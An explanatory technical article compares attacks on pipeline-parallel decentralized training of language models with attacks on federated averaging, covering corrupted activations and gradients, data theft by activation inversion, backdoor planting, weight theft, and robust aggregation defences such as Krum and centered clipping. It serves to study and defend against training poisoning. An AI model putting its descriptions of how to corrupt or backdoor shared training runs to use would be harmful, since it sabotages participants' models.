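# How pipeline-parallel training on untrusted machines can be attacked, compared with federated averaging

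## What the machines hold and send in each kind of training

Distributed training uses many computers at once to train one machine-learning model. Developers of large language models, neural networks that predict the next piece of a text, usually do this in a datacenter, where one organisation owns all the processors and very fast links connect them. Decentralized training uses machines that belong to different people and communicate over the ordinary internet. In an open run, anyone with suitable hardware can take part, and the organiser cannot inspect participants' machines. Some participants may be careless, curious about other people's data, or hostile.

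A group of untrusted machines can divide the work of training a model in two basic ways. In federated averaging, every machine holds the whole model, trains it on its own share of the data and sends back the changes. In pipeline parallelism, each machine holds only some of the model's layers, and the machines pass intermediate results along a chain. What a dishonest participant can do depends largely on what its machine holds, sends and receives, which differs between the two methods.

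### One training step

A neural network is a sequence of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights (or parameters), applies a fixed non-linear function and passes the result on. The layers of a language model are more complex but follow the same pattern.

A training step begins with the forward pass, in which the network predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) in a stretch of text. The loss is a single number that measures how wrong those predictions were. In the backward pass, the computer works back through the layers and finds how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. It then applies a rule called the optimizer, which uses these derivatives to adjust the weights to lower the loss.

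Now cut the layers into $p$ consecutive blocks, or stages. Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues (2026), in *SENTINEL*, write such a model as a composition of functions, $F(x) = f_p \circ f_{p-1} \circ \cdots \circ f_1(x)$. If $\theta_s$ stands for the weights of stage $s$ and $h_s$ for its output, then

$$h_s = f_s(h_{s-1};\, \theta_s), \qquad h_0 = x.$$

The array $h_s$ is an activation. The loss $L$ depends on the last one, $h_p$, and on the tokens that really came next. The activation gradient $g_s = \partial L / \partial h_s$ has the same shape as $h_s$: for each number in the activation, it gives the rate at which the loss changes with that number. Starting from $g_p$, the backward pass applies the chain rule one stage at a time:

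$$g_{s-1} = \left(\frac{\partial h_s}{\partial h_{s-1}}\right)^{\!\top} g_s, \qquad \nabla_{\theta_s} L = \left(\frac{\partial h_s}{\partial \theta_s}\right)^{\!\top} g_s.$$

The left-hand equation gives the activation gradient that the previous stage needs. The right-hand equation gives the weight gradient, which the optimizer uses to update stage $s$.

*OptPipe* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a simplified model in which a stage has a single weight matrix $W$. The stage computes $z = W h_{s-1}$ and then $h_s = \sigma(z)$, where $\sigma$ is the non-linear function. In the backward pass, it multiplies the incoming $g_s$ by the slope of $\sigma$ to get $\nabla_z L$. It then sends back $g_{s-1} = W^\top \nabla_z L$ and keeps the weight gradient $\nabla_W L = \nabla_z L \, h_{s-1}^\top$. The weight gradient therefore depends on both the activation $h_{s-1}$ from the stage before and the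 activation gradient $g_s$ from the stage after. If either is false, an honest stage will make a false change to its own weights even if its own arithmetic is correct.

The chain rule allows this computation to be split across machines. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) cuts a toy network in two, passes the activation and its gradient across the cut by hand, and gets the same gradients as in the uncut network, without even a rounding difference. Each device needs from the next only the gradient with respect to the activation it sent. This makes the system easier to build but harder to secure, because the device learns nothing about how its neighbour computed that gradient.

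### One round of federated averaging

McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, devised federated averaging at Google for training on phones, where the useful data were too private or too bulky to upload. A central server runs the process in rounds:

1. The server picks a random set of machines and sends each of them the current weights $w_t$.
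2. Machine $k$ runs ordinary training steps on its own $n_k$ examples, perhaps going through them several times, and ends with weights $w_{t+1}^k$.
3. It returns those weights, or equivalently the difference $\Delta_k = w_{t+1}^k - w_t$. This is the model update.
4. The server averages the results, giving more weight to machines with more data.

If $K$ machines took part and had $n$ examples between them, the new model is

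$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k = w_t + \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, \Delta_k.$$

When each machine takes one gradient step over all its data, this average equals one ordinary step on the pooled data. With more local steps, the two are no longer equal, but the machines communicate less. McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than with synchronized gradient steps. Each machine runs the complete forward and backward pass itself, so no activations leave it. The method also works beyond phones. Snewin's *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack* describes DiLoCo, a method for training large language models with little communication, as a variant of federated averaging.

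### One microbatch through a pipeline

Li and colleagues give the example of a 32-layer model split across four processors, with layers 1 to 8 on the first, 9 to 16 on the second, and so on. Suppose each processor is in a machine owned by a different person. The first machine converts a few training sequences into arrays of numbers, runs its eight layers on them and sends the output, the activation $h_1$, to the second machine. The second and third machines each run their own layers on what they receive and send the result to the next machine. The fourth runs the last eight layers to finish the prediction, then computes the loss by comparing the prediction with the true next tokens.

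The fourth machine then starts the backward pass. It computes the weight gradient for layers 25 to 32, keeps it, and sends the activation gradient $g_3$ to the third machine. The third machine does the same for its own layers, and so on until the first machine has its weight gradient. Each machine adds up its weight gradients over many passes. Once the group has processed a full batch, each machine's optimizer updates the weights of its stage.

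A microbatch is the small group of sequences that moves through the pipeline together. With only one microbatch in the pipeline, three of the four machines would be idle at any moment, so practical systems process several at once.

| | Federated averaging | Pipeline parallelism |
|---|---|---|
| What a machine holds | All the weights and its own training data | The weights of one stage; the first stage also handles the text, and the last one the correct next tokens |
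| What it receives | The current weights of the whole model | Activations from the previous stage, activation gradients from the next |
| What it sends | One model update | Activations to the next stage, activation gradients to the previous one |
| To whom | The server, or the group that computes the average | Its neighbours in the chain, directly or through a relay |
| How often | Once a round, often after many local steps | Once forward and once backward for every microbatch |
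| What stays inside | Text, activations, activation gradients | Weight gradients and weights, if the stage has no replicas |

Lu, Dai and colleagues (2024) point out in *Position*, an early study of the security of pipeline training, that in federated learning the server exchanges messages with each worker once per iteration, whereas in a pipeline the number of exchanges grows with the number of stages. Any defence that inspects messages has to run at every exchange.

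### How large the messages are

Snewin, who works at Pluralis Research, a developer of decentralized training systems, uses a model of 7.5 billion parameters as an illustration. An uncompressed update to the whole model, stored as 32-bit (four-byte) numbers, is 30 GB. The size of a pipeline message depends on the length of the text and the width of the model, meaning how many numbers represent each token. One sequence of 4,096 tokens at width 4,096 gives an activation of 4,096 × 4,096 × 4 bytes, about 67 MB, and the gradient that comes back is the same size. Over a home connection of 100 megabits per second, sending the update would take 40 minutes and sending the activation a little over five seconds.

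One update is therefore about as large as 450 activations, but the pipeline can still send more data. A training step on a batch of 2,048 such sequences would send about 137 GB forward across each boundary and another 137 GB back. Snewin calculates that a single forward pass would take about three minutes if all 32 layers were on separate machines.

For this reason, nobody runs such a pipeline over home connections without compression. Pluralis uses what it calls subspace networks, which confine the activations at every boundary to a small set of directions that all stages share. A sender transmits a few dozen coordinates for each token instead of several thousand numbers, which shrinks the message about a hundredfold. The receiver rebuilds the full activation exactly, so compression doesn't hide any of it from the receiver. Model updates also compress well. In a 2025 run, Pluralis achieved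 64-fold compression of the gradients that machines averaged. The 30 GB and 67 MB figures are best read as uncompressed sizes that show how the two kinds of message scale.

### Why anyone splits a model across strangers' machines

The main reason is memory. *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) counts what a processor must store to train with Adam, a very common optimizer, in the usual mixture of 16-bit and 32-bit numbers. Each parameter needs two bytes for the weight, two for its gradient and twelve for the optimizer's records, which include a more precise copy of the weight. At sixteen bytes per parameter, the 7.5-billion-parameter model takes 120 GB, not counting activations. A good consumer graphics card has 24 or 32 GB. Moving the optimizer's records to the computer's ordinary memory helps, but the weights, gradients and activations still take up space on the card, and the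 models people most want to train are far larger than this one. Plain federated averaging excludes every participant whose machine cannot train the complete model.

*ZeRO* offers another solution, in which machines that work on different data divide the weights, gradients and optimizer records among themselves and fetch the pieces as they need them. This works well inside a datacenter, but *SWARM Parallelism* (Ryabinin, Dettmers and colleagues, 2023) points out that the traffic grows with the number of parameters, which is a problem over slow links. Pipeline traffic grows only with the size of the activations. In the paper's simplified model, each stage multiplies $n \times n$ matrices, which takes time proportional to $n^3$, and sends the result, which takes time proportional to $n^2$. Communication therefore takes a smaller share of the time as the model grows, which the paper calls the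 square-cube law, and a pipeline over home internet connections becomes more practical.

### From SWARM to Agora

A plain pipeline runs at the speed of its slowest machine and stops when any machine leaves, so it would not last long on machines run by strangers. Ryabinin and colleagues built a system called SWARM that assigns each stage to several machines, called replicas. For each microbatch, processes called trainers form a temporary chain by choosing one replica per stage, favouring faster machines. If a machine does not respond, the trainer bans it for a few minutes and sends the microbatch to another replica. The replicas of a stage also average their weight gradients before each optimizer step to keep their weights the same. The team used SWARM to train a language model with one billion shared parameters (about 13 billion if each layer had its own) on cheap rented servers with connections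 below 200 megabits per second.

SWARM is therefore a hybrid, with pipeline parallelism between stages and data parallelism within each one, and practical systems for open participation have followed the same design. A worker in a hybrid can send a bad activation or activation gradient to a neighbouring stage, and it can also put bad numbers into the average it shares with the other replicas of its stage. SWARM was designed more for unreliable machines than for dishonest ones. Banning workers that don't respond does not stop one that responds promptly with the wrong numbers, and Dolatabadi and colleagues note that SWARM's workers exchange activations and gradients without any verification.

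The largest public example so far is Agora, which Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues built at Pluralis (*Agora*, 2026). From 14 May to 23 June 2026, they used it to train Pluralis-8B, a model with 8.6 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens of text. Over those 40 days, 330 contributor nodes took part, with at most about 60 present at a time. Most were consumer graphics cards on internet connections. Nodes joined 669 times and left 607 times during the run.

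The model had seven stages. Pluralis ran the first and last, and contributors could join only the middle five, each of which held four of the model's 32 transformer blocks. A typical middle stage had 12 contributor machines and four Pluralis machines, so outsiders were the majority. Each replica applied its own weight gradients, and every 20 steps the replicas in a stage averaged 5 per cent of the stage's weights, a different 5 per cent each time. In SWARM, replicas instead average gradients at every step. The Pluralis method is close in structure to federated averaging within a single stage, except that the workers train on activations from other machines rather than their own data.

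Each step used 2,048 sequences, and each sequence crossed six boundaries forward and six backward, which makes 24,576 crossings per step. Over 60,000 steps, a defender would have had roughly 1.5 billion crossings to watch.

In that run, a trainer collected the activations from each stage, kept a copy and forwarded them to the next, so workers never sent activations directly to one another. Pluralis has since dropped this relay. Its *Training Architecture* describes each worker picking a machine in the next stage and sending its activations there directly, and its *What is Agora?* lists a 13-billion-parameter run in September 2026, on 62.4 billion tokens, as a test of the new arrangement. The change removes a natural place to inspect traffic. Dolatabadi and colleagues had proposed adding their verifier nodes, trusted machines that check the messages between stages, to the trainers. Pluralis'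 *Overview* lists defence against hostile participants as future work that Agora does not yet include.

### Two attackers and four aims

Research on these systems considers two kinds of dishonest participant. A Byzantine worker may send anything, and not always out of malice. Snewin mentions a worker that returns random gradients because they take less computation to produce than correct ones, and a faulty graphics card can have much the same effect. An honest-but-curious worker does its job correctly and sends only what it should, but it stores what it receives and tries to extract secrets from it. Checking whether its output is correct cannot expose it.

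Lu and colleagues similarly distinguish between an attacker who quietly steals training data and a more capable one who alters the messages. Like Dolatabadi and colleagues, they assume that the first and last stages are honest, because those stages handle the text and compute the loss. The typical attacker in this literature therefore controls a middle stage. One person can both steal data and alter messages, or control several machines.

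An attacker may have any of four aims. The crudest is to corrupt training so that the model learns badly or not at all. In federated averaging, the attacker's update is averaged with everyone else's before it changes the model, whereas in a pipeline the next machine uses the attacker's bad message directly in its computation.

An attacker may also want to read the training data. In federated averaging, a machine keeps its own text and sends only an update, while a pipeline stage receives an activation for every microbatch, computed from text that may belong to someone else. Reconstructing text from these activations is called activation inversion.

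The attacker may also want to plant a backdoor, an unwanted behaviour that the finished model shows only when a chosen trigger appears in its input. In federated averaging, the attacker can train a full copy of the model on examples they choose. An attacker who controls a middle stage of a pipeline normally can't choose the text or the loss, and can work only with that stage's layers and messages.

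The last aim is to steal the model's weights. This is hardly an attack in federated averaging, because the server sends every participant the complete model at the start of each round. In a pipeline, each worker gets only one stage. Avraham and colleagues present this as an advantage, because a model that nobody can copy whole keeps its value for the people who jointly trained it.

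## Why defences that compare updates do not carry over

Researchers have worked on defences against Byzantine workers since at least 2017, nearly always for training in which every machine holds the whole model. Most of these defences compare several machines' estimates of the same quantity. The honest estimates lie close together, so they can outweigh a bad one. In federated averaging, every machine sends its own estimate of the change that would improve the shared model.

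### Outvoting a bad report

Suppose five machines each report how much to change a single weight. Four honest ones report 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.0, and the fifth reports −50. The mean is −9.2, so a server that averages would push the weight far in the wrong direction. The median, the middle value when the reports are sorted, is 1.0.

An attacker who knows the other reports can also steer the mean precisely. To make it −1, the fifth machine sends −9. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that this works for every weighted average. If the server computes $\sum_i \lambda_i V_i$ from the reports $V_i$ and the attacker wants the result $U$, the attacker sends

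$$V_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\Big(U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \lambda_i V_i\Big).$$

One bad machine among a thousand can therefore control the result. The median in the example stays at 1.0 whatever the fifth machine sends.

Robust aggregation means combining updates by a rule that a minority of bad ones cannot control. Each update contains millions or billions of numbers, so there are several ways to define the middle of a set of updates. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each number separately. The trimmed mean drops the $f$ highest and $f$ lowest values of each number and averages the rest, where $f$ is the number of bad machines the defender wants to tolerate.

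Blanchard and colleagues proposed a rule called Krum, which treats each update as a single point in space and selects one that has close neighbours. Each of the $n$ updates gets a score,

$$s(i) = \sum_{j \in N_i} \lVert V_i - V_j \rVert^2,$$

where $N_i$ contains the $n - f - 2$ updates nearest to $V_i$. The server uses the update with the lowest score. In the example, with $f = 1$, only the two nearest neighbours count. The reports of 1.0 each score 0.01, those of 0.9 and 1.1 score 0.02, and −50 scores about 5,192, so Krum returns 1.0. Counting only near neighbours matters. If the score included every distance, two attackers could cooperate: one would send a remote point to drag the average away, and the other would send that average and win.

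Centered clipping, from Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, limits how hard any report can pull. The server starts from a reference point $v$, usually the result of the previous round, and moves it to

$$v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (x_i - v)\,\min\!\left(1, \frac{\tau}{\lVert x_i - v\rVert}\right).$$

Here $x_i$ is the report of machine $i$, and $\tau$ is the largest pull the server allows from any one report. With $v = 1.0$ and $\tau = 0.2$, the pulls from the honest machines in the example cancel out. The report of −50 pulls by 0.2 instead of 51, so the result is 0.96, and the server does not need to identify the bad machine.

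These rules need different numbers of honest machines. *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?* (Malkani, 2026), an audit of aggregation rules on hospital data, gives the requirements for Krum and Bulyan. Bulyan is a stricter rule that uses Krum to choose candidates and then trims their extreme values. The last column of the table below applies the requirements to 16 machines, the size of a typical middle stage in Agora.

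| Rule | Result for the five reports | Reports needed to tolerate $f$ bad ones | Bad ones tolerated among 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | −9.2 | No number is enough | 0 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 1.0 | $2f + 1$ | 7 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.97 | $2f + 1$ | 7 |
| Krum | 1.0 | $2f + 3$ | 6 |
| Bulyan | Needs at least seven reports | $4f + 3$ | 3 |
| Centered clipping | 0.96 | Original proof allows up to 10 per cent bad | 1 |

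The thresholds depend partly on the proofs. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) makes a small change to Krum and extends its guarantee to any minority of bad machines, although the possible error grows as that minority approaches half. No rule can give such a guarantee when half or more of the machines are bad. Karimireddy and colleagues show that some error is unavoidable even below that limit, because a bad report can look like an honest one when honest reports differ. This error is proportional to the share of bad machines and to how much the honest reports vary.

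### Testing an update by its effect on the loss

A model update has another advantage for a defender: anyone with the current model can apply it and see whether the model improves. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, built a scheme called Gauntlet on this principle. They used it for a data-parallel run that anyone could join without approval, with payment in cryptocurrency for useful work. A machine called a validator grades the update $\Delta_p$ from participant $p$ by

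$$\text{LossScore}_p = L(\theta, D) - L(\theta - \beta \Delta_p, D),$$

where $\theta$ is the current model, $D$ is a random sample of training text and $\beta$ is a small step size. A positive score means that the update lowered the loss.

These scores vary from round to round, even when a participant's behaviour does not change. The validator therefore ranks a few randomly chosen participants against one another each round and keeps a running rating, like those used for game players. It also assigns each participant its own portion of text and checks whether the participant's update improves the model more on that text than on other text. Someone who copies another participant's update, or registers twice and submits the same work, should show no such advantage.

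Lidin and colleagues trained a model of 1.2 billion parameters this way over 20,000 rounds. In each round they averaged the updates of the 15 top-rated participants, after scaling them so that a huge one could not dominate. The model scored 51.0 per cent on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, the same as the conventionally trained model they compared it with. This is good evidence that an open run can produce a normal model, but weaker evidence of security, since nobody knows how many participants attacked. The team's controlled simulations included a participant who used more data and one who fell behind, but no deliberate saboteur. The team acknowledges that the scores may miss some malicious behaviour, and that a bad update can enter the average before its sender's rating falls.

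Gauntlet also needs a validator that holds the whole model in the same state as the participants' copies. A validator cannot apply an activation from the middle of a pipeline, because the activation is not a proposed change to the model. A trusted machine with all the later stages could finish the forward pass and measure the loss, but the loss on one microbatch depends heavily on how predictable its text is.

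### The argument of Lu and colleagues

Lu and colleagues argue that the defences of federated learning cannot simply move to pipelines. The core of their case has four steps:

1. Robust aggregation needs several comparable reports.
2. Only one machine computes a given stage's output for a given microbatch, so that output has no counterpart.
3. The next stage has no other source for its input and must use what arrives.
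4. Aggregation therefore cannot protect the boundary between two stages.

Aggregation needs comparable reports, since the median of one number is that number. This limitation applies only to aggregation, so a defender may still catch a bad message by repeating the computation or by checking the message's statistics against those of earlier messages.

Lu and colleagues illustrate the next stage's dependence with a malicious stage that sends only zeros, which they say an honest next stage could not recognise as false. This is a poor example, because a working layer would almost never output all zeros and a one-line check would catch them. Flipping the sign of every number, as they do in their own experiments, is a better example because each number keeps its usual size. The next stage could wait for the activation to be checked before using it, but the machines after it might then stand idle.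 A federated server has to collect the updates before using them, so comparing them adds little delay.

Lu and colleagues claim that an output has no counterpart to compare it with, but they assume a pipeline with one machine per stage. They argue that most organisers cannot afford more. SWARM and Agora, however, give every stage several replicas.

### Replicas that process different text

Each replica normally works on its own microbatch. If one receives a recipe, another a court judgment and a third some computer code, their activations can differ widely even when all three replicas are honest, because the activations represent different texts. The median of the three would represent none of the texts, and the next stage needs the recipe's activations to predict the rest of the recipe. Activation gradients have the same problem, because each one belongs to a particular microbatch.

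Weight gradients are different because training deliberately averages them. If $L_b$ is the loss on microbatch $b$ and a batch contains $B$ of them, then

$$\nabla_{\theta_s}\!\left(\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} L_b\right) = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \nabla_{\theta_s} L_b .$$

Each replica's weight gradient is a noisy estimate of the whole batch's gradient, so the replicas' gradients are comparable even though their texts differ. Training has no similar use for an average activation.

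Dolatabadi and colleagues tried comparing activations across replicas anyway. In their experiment, some workers attacked by sending activations from earlier steps, and the defence compared each worker's message with the average of all the replicas' messages at that step. It caught every attacker, but more than three quarters of the workers it flagged were honest, and the final loss was 6.248. Comparing messages with an average built up over many steps produced no false accusations and a loss of 3.826, about the same as in training without an attack. The experiment does not isolate the effect of replicas processing different texts, because attackers can also shift a plain average, and a median might have done better. It does show that having replicas is not enough to make their activations usefully comparable.

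Robust aggregation can still protect the point where replicas combine their weight gradients. Dolatabadi and colleagues replaced the ordinary average there with Krum and then with Bulyan, while a separate defence checked the messages between stages. Under a mixture of attacks, the final loss was 3.873 with Krum and 3.883 with Bulyan, against 3.840 for training without attacks. The attackers corrupted activations and activation gradients but did not attack the averaging, so the test shows that the two kinds of defence can run together, not that Krum or Bulyan stopped an attack. The usual guarantees would not have held in this test either, because it had eight replicas, and with three malicious workers Krum needs nine and Bulyan fifteen.

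Robust averaging within a stage also depends on honest replicas reporting good weight gradients, but an honest replica that receives a false activation computes a bad one. For example, eight pipelines running side by side could have one attacker in each of the five middle stages, with every attacker in a different pipeline. No stage then has more than one attacker among its eight replicas, but five of the eight activations that reach the last stage have passed through an attacker's machine. Most of the weight gradients there may therefore be wrong, even though every machine in that stage is honest.

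### Sending one microbatch to several replicas

An organiser can make outputs comparable again by giving several replicas the same microbatch. If the replicas have identical weights, their outputs should agree except for tiny rounding differences. The organiser can therefore compare them much more strictly than model updates, which differ even when everyone is honest. Two replicas are enough to reveal a disagreement. With $2f + 1$ replicas, the honest ones can outvote $f$ bad machines, so three are enough if one is bad.

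Comparing activations this way means that three machines do the job of one. Dolatabadi and colleagues calculate that checking every worker with one duplicate would cut the speed of their system from 12,966 tokens per second to 6,483. Federated averaging needs almost no extra work for its comparison, because the machines already produce their updates on different data and all of that work helps to train the model. Lu and colleagues recognise this trade-off when they discuss adding pipelines, but an extra pipeline supplies a comparable activation only if it processes the same text, and extra pipelines are usually added to process more text.

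Agora's replicas never average all their weights at once, so their weights drift slightly apart. Two honest replicas would therefore give somewhat different outputs even for the same microbatch, and a defender would also have to allow for that difference.

Lu and colleagues are therefore right about any pipeline that processes each microbatch once, with or without replicas. The obstacle to comparison is the extra computation needed to repeat the work, not the structure of the pipeline.

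### Small deviations that add up

Robust aggregation has serious limits in federated training too. *Fall of Empires* (2019) gives an example in which three honest machines send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, with a mean of 0.1, and two attackers send −4 and −2. The median is −0.1, which comes from an honest machine but has the wrong sign, so the model moves in the wrong direction. Krum has a similar weakness. If the attackers all send the same small negative multiple of the honest average, their updates are identical and close to the rest, which gives them the low scores that Krum favours.

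*A Little Is Enough* (2019) showed that small changes to many parameters could evade the defences of its time and either spoil training or plant a backdoor. The attackers keep each number within the normal range of variation among honest reports. Each round looks unremarkable, but the errors all point the same way and accumulate. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that no rule that uses only the current round's reports can fully prevent this. They propose that each worker send a running average of its gradients. Averaging over time tends to cancel honest noise but not a steady push, which makes the push easier to limit.

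*Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2021) combines centered clipping with random checks and needs no trusted server. Each machine aggregates one slice of the gradient. All the machines publish short fingerprints of their gradients before a joint random draw decides whose work to check. The checkers recompute the selected gradients from the public data, and the group bans any machine that cheated or made a false accusation. In a test with an image classifier, seven of 16 machines attacked in several ways, and the group usually banned all seven within 150 steps. When two machines at a time acted as checkers, which used an eighth of the computing power, the model recovered its accuracy against every attack.

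The method of having a checker repeat a gradient covers only data parallelism. It relies on the checker having the full model and the same training data as everyone else. To repeat a pipeline stage's weight gradient, a checker would also need trustworthy copies of the messages that the stage received from its neighbours.

### Honest machines that disagree

An honest hospital with unusual patients may send an unusual update. As *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (2026) notes, the server has to separate such updates from attacks without knowing who is honest. *SpectralKrum* (2025) describes how Krum can switch between groups of honest machines, or select a well-placed attack as the consensus. Rare examples can reduce accuracy even without attackers. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a classifier on handwritten digits, with half the examples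 from one class, a quarter from the next and so on. Krum and two kinds of median reached only about 75 per cent accuracy, the combined share of the two most common classes, because they kept discarding gradients from the others.

Malkani's audit shows that this becomes awkward in small groups. It covers eight rules and 54,214 training runs on real data from groups of four or six hospitals or regions. In the skin-cancer data, one centre held 53.4 per cent of the training images. When the server weighted each centre by its amount of data, the largest centre alone determined the median, and an attack from it lowered the accuracy of the rules that use such weights by 16 to 25 percentage points. With equal weights, the loss was 2 to 4 points, but the rules tended to discount whichever institution sent the most unusual updates. In two of the three datasets, these were often the larger institutions.

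Pipelines may have an advantage over federated averaging when a defence compares updates. When the organiser runs the first stage and hands out text at random, the replicas of a stage see similar mixtures of text, so their weight gradients differ mainly by chance. This is close to the assumption in Blanchard and colleagues' proof that honest workers draw their data from the same source. Federated averaging on private data often violates that assumption.

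### Fake identities

Every majority rule fails if one person can register under many identities. Karimireddy and colleagues suggest that participants register in advance, perhaps with identification, which the organisers of an open run may not want to require. Gorbunov and colleagues would make each newcomer compute correct gradients for some time before its work counts, so that an attacker's influence depends on computing power rather than the number of accounts. Gauntlet pays more for one strong contribution than for several weak ones, and it assigns participants separate data, which makes duplicate work less rewarding.

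Splitting the machines into stages makes a majority easier to capture. With 80 machines in federated averaging, an attacker needs about 40 to defeat a median. If the same 80 form five stages of 16, eight are enough for an attacker who can choose which stage they join. The organiser can make this harder by assigning machines to stages at random. Dolatabadi and colleagues give a formula for how many malicious machines such a system can contain while every stage probably has an honest majority. For five stages of 16, the formula gives a limit of nine malicious machines if that probability must be at least 95 per cent. The formula is cautious, so the system might tolerate more.

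## How one corrupted message spreads through the pipeline

In a pipeline, the next machine computes with a corrupted message before any vote can happen, and honest machines then pass the error on. How far the error spreads depends on whether the attacker corrupts an activation on the forward pass or an activation gradient on the backward pass.

### Forward and backward corruption

If stage $s$ sends $h_s + \delta$ instead of $h_s$, every later stage computes correctly on a corrupted input and produces a corrupted output. The prediction and the loss are then wrong too, so the backward pass starts from a corrupted activation gradient. Each stage's weight gradient depends on the activation that entered it and the activation gradient that came back. Both are corrupted in the stages after $s$, while only the activation gradient is corrupted in stage $s$ and the stages before it. A single corrupted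 activation therefore corrupts the weight gradients of the whole model.

Now suppose stage $s$ runs its forward pass correctly but sends back a false activation gradient. The forward pass is over, so the prediction, the loss and the weight gradients from stage $s$ onward are correct. Only the stages before $s$ update their weights incorrectly. In Agora's model, where outsiders could join stages two to six of seven, a false activation from any of those stages would affect all seven. A false activation gradient from stage two would affect only stage one, and one from stage six would affect the first five stages.

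Later stages are also affected at the next step, when the early stages use their badly adjusted weights to compute the activations that the later stages receive. But those activations still come from the real text, and the later stages can partly adapt to them.

### A model with three weights

A small numerical example shows the difference. Three machines each hold one weight and multiply their input by it. The first input is 1 and the weights are 2, 3 and 0.5, so the activations are 2, 6 and 3. The correct output is 2, and the loss is half the squared error, $\tfrac12(3-2)^2 = 0.5$.

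On the backward pass, the activation gradients are $g_3 = 3 - 2 = 1$, $g_2 = 0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$ and $g_1 = 3 \times 0.5 = 1.5$. Each weight gradient is the stage's input multiplied by the activation gradient of its output, which gives 1.5, 1 and 6 for stages 1, 2 and 3.

If the second machine sends −6 instead of 6, the third machine predicts −3. The error changes from 1 to −5, and the weight gradients become −7.5, −5 and 30. If the second machine instead flips only the sign of the activation gradient it returns, the first weight gradient becomes −1.5 and the others stay correct. The last column of the table shows the model's next prediction, made with no corrupted messages, after each machine subtracts 0.02 times its gradient from its weight.

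| What the second machine does | Gradient of weight 1 | Gradient of weight 2 | Gradient of weight 3 | Next prediction (correct answer 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works honestly | 1.5 | 1 | 6 | 2.23 |
| Flips the sign of its activation | −7.5 | −5 | 30 | −0.67 |
| Sends zero as its activation | −3 | −2 | 0 | 3.13 |
| Flips the sign of the activation gradient | −1.5 | 1 | 6 | 2.30 |
| Sends zero as the activation gradient | 0 | 1 | 6 | 2.26 |

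Both backward attacks leave the model almost as good as an honest step would. The forward flip pushes the first two weights in the wrong direction. It pushes the third in the right direction, because the error and the input both changed sign, but it pushes it five times too far. With a step half as large, the forward flip would bring the prediction to 1.27, which is closer to 2 than the original 3, so one false message does not always leave the model worse than it was.

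### The same trick in federated averaging

Suppose ten federated workers all compute the same update $\Delta$, and one of them reverses its sign. The mean is

$$\frac{9\Delta - \Delta}{10} = 0.8\,\Delta,$$

so the model still moves in the right direction, at 80 per cent of the proper speed. The attacker can still wreck a plain average by scaling the update up. Sending $-100\Delta$, for example, makes the mean $-9.1\Delta$, unless the server limits the length of each update.

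A single pipeline has no honest replicas to dilute an attack, so a fairer comparison with ten federated workers is ten copies of the three-weight pipeline, with one second-stage machine flipping the sign of its activation. After the replicas of each stage average their weight gradients, the results are 0.6, 0.4 and 8.4 instead of 1.5, 1 and 6. The signs are right again, but the steps for the first two weights are only 40 per cent of the correct size, and the step for the third is 40 per cent too large. The damage is greater than in the federated case because the honest machines at other stages turned the attacker's −6, a number of ordinary size, into gradients five times larger than normal.

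A federated worker could compute the same bad gradients privately and send them to the server, but they would arrive as one report from one identifiable sender. In the pipeline, a corrupted message causes honest machines in other stages to produce bad gradients too, which makes it hard to tell which stage is to blame.

Attackers in a pipeline also reach more of the training data, because every microbatch has to pass through every stage. If a share $q$ of the workers is bad in each of $m$ open stages, and microbatches take random routes, the share of microbatches that meet at least one bad worker is

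$$1 - (1-q)^m .$$

If one worker in ten is bad and each of Agora's five open stages picks a worker independently at random, a batch has a 41 per cent chance of passing through at least one bad worker. In federated averaging, the same proportion of bad workers would supply 10 per cent of the updates if all workers were weighted equally.

### A bound on the damage

Dolatabadi and colleagues offer a bound on how far false activations can change the weight gradient of the stage that sends them. If a share $\gamma_s$ of the replicas of stage $s$ is malicious, and each shifts its activation by a distance of at most $\varepsilon$, the average weight gradient of that stage changes by

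$$\lVert \Delta \nabla_{\theta_s} L \rVert \le \gamma_s\, G_s\, \varepsilon, \qquad G_s = L_\theta^{(s)} \prod_{j=s+1}^{p} L_f^{(j)} .$$

$L_f^{(j)}$ is the largest factor by which stage $j$ can magnify a small change in its input, and $L_\theta^{(s)}$ is the largest factor by which stage $s$ can magnify a small change in its weights. If each of three later stages can double a disturbance, the product is 8, and if each halves it, the product is one eighth. Dolatabadi and colleagues infer that attacks on early stages are usually more dangerous because more stages follow. This holds only if later stages tend to magnify disturbances, which the team does not measure.

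The formula covers only the weight gradient of stage $s$, but a false activation also changes the gradients of every other stage. It also assumes a small disturbance, so it doesn't cover zeros or sign flips. Because it gives only an upper limit, it can't predict which of two attacks will do more harm.

The derivation also wrongly counts the sensitivity of each later stage only once. A disturbance passes through those stages twice, because it changes the error on the way forward and the changed error then comes back through them. In the three-weight model, the flip shifts the second activation by 12. The second weight gradient changes by $2 \times 0.5^2 \times 12 = 6$, and the formula gives a limit of $2 \times 0.5 \times 12 = 12$, so the limit holds. If the third weight were 2 instead of 0.5, the gradient would change by 96, but the formula would give a limit of only 48. The formula helps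 explain why the later stages matter, but it doesn't guarantee an upper limit on the change.

### The first demonstration

Lu and colleagues were the first to show this kind of damage in real language models. They split each model across six machines and let an attacker control one stage, never the first or the last. In the forward attack, the stage flipped the sign of its activation. In the backward attack, it replaced the activation gradient with random numbers from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The attack rate, which is the probability that the attacker tampered, was either 0.3 or 0.7.

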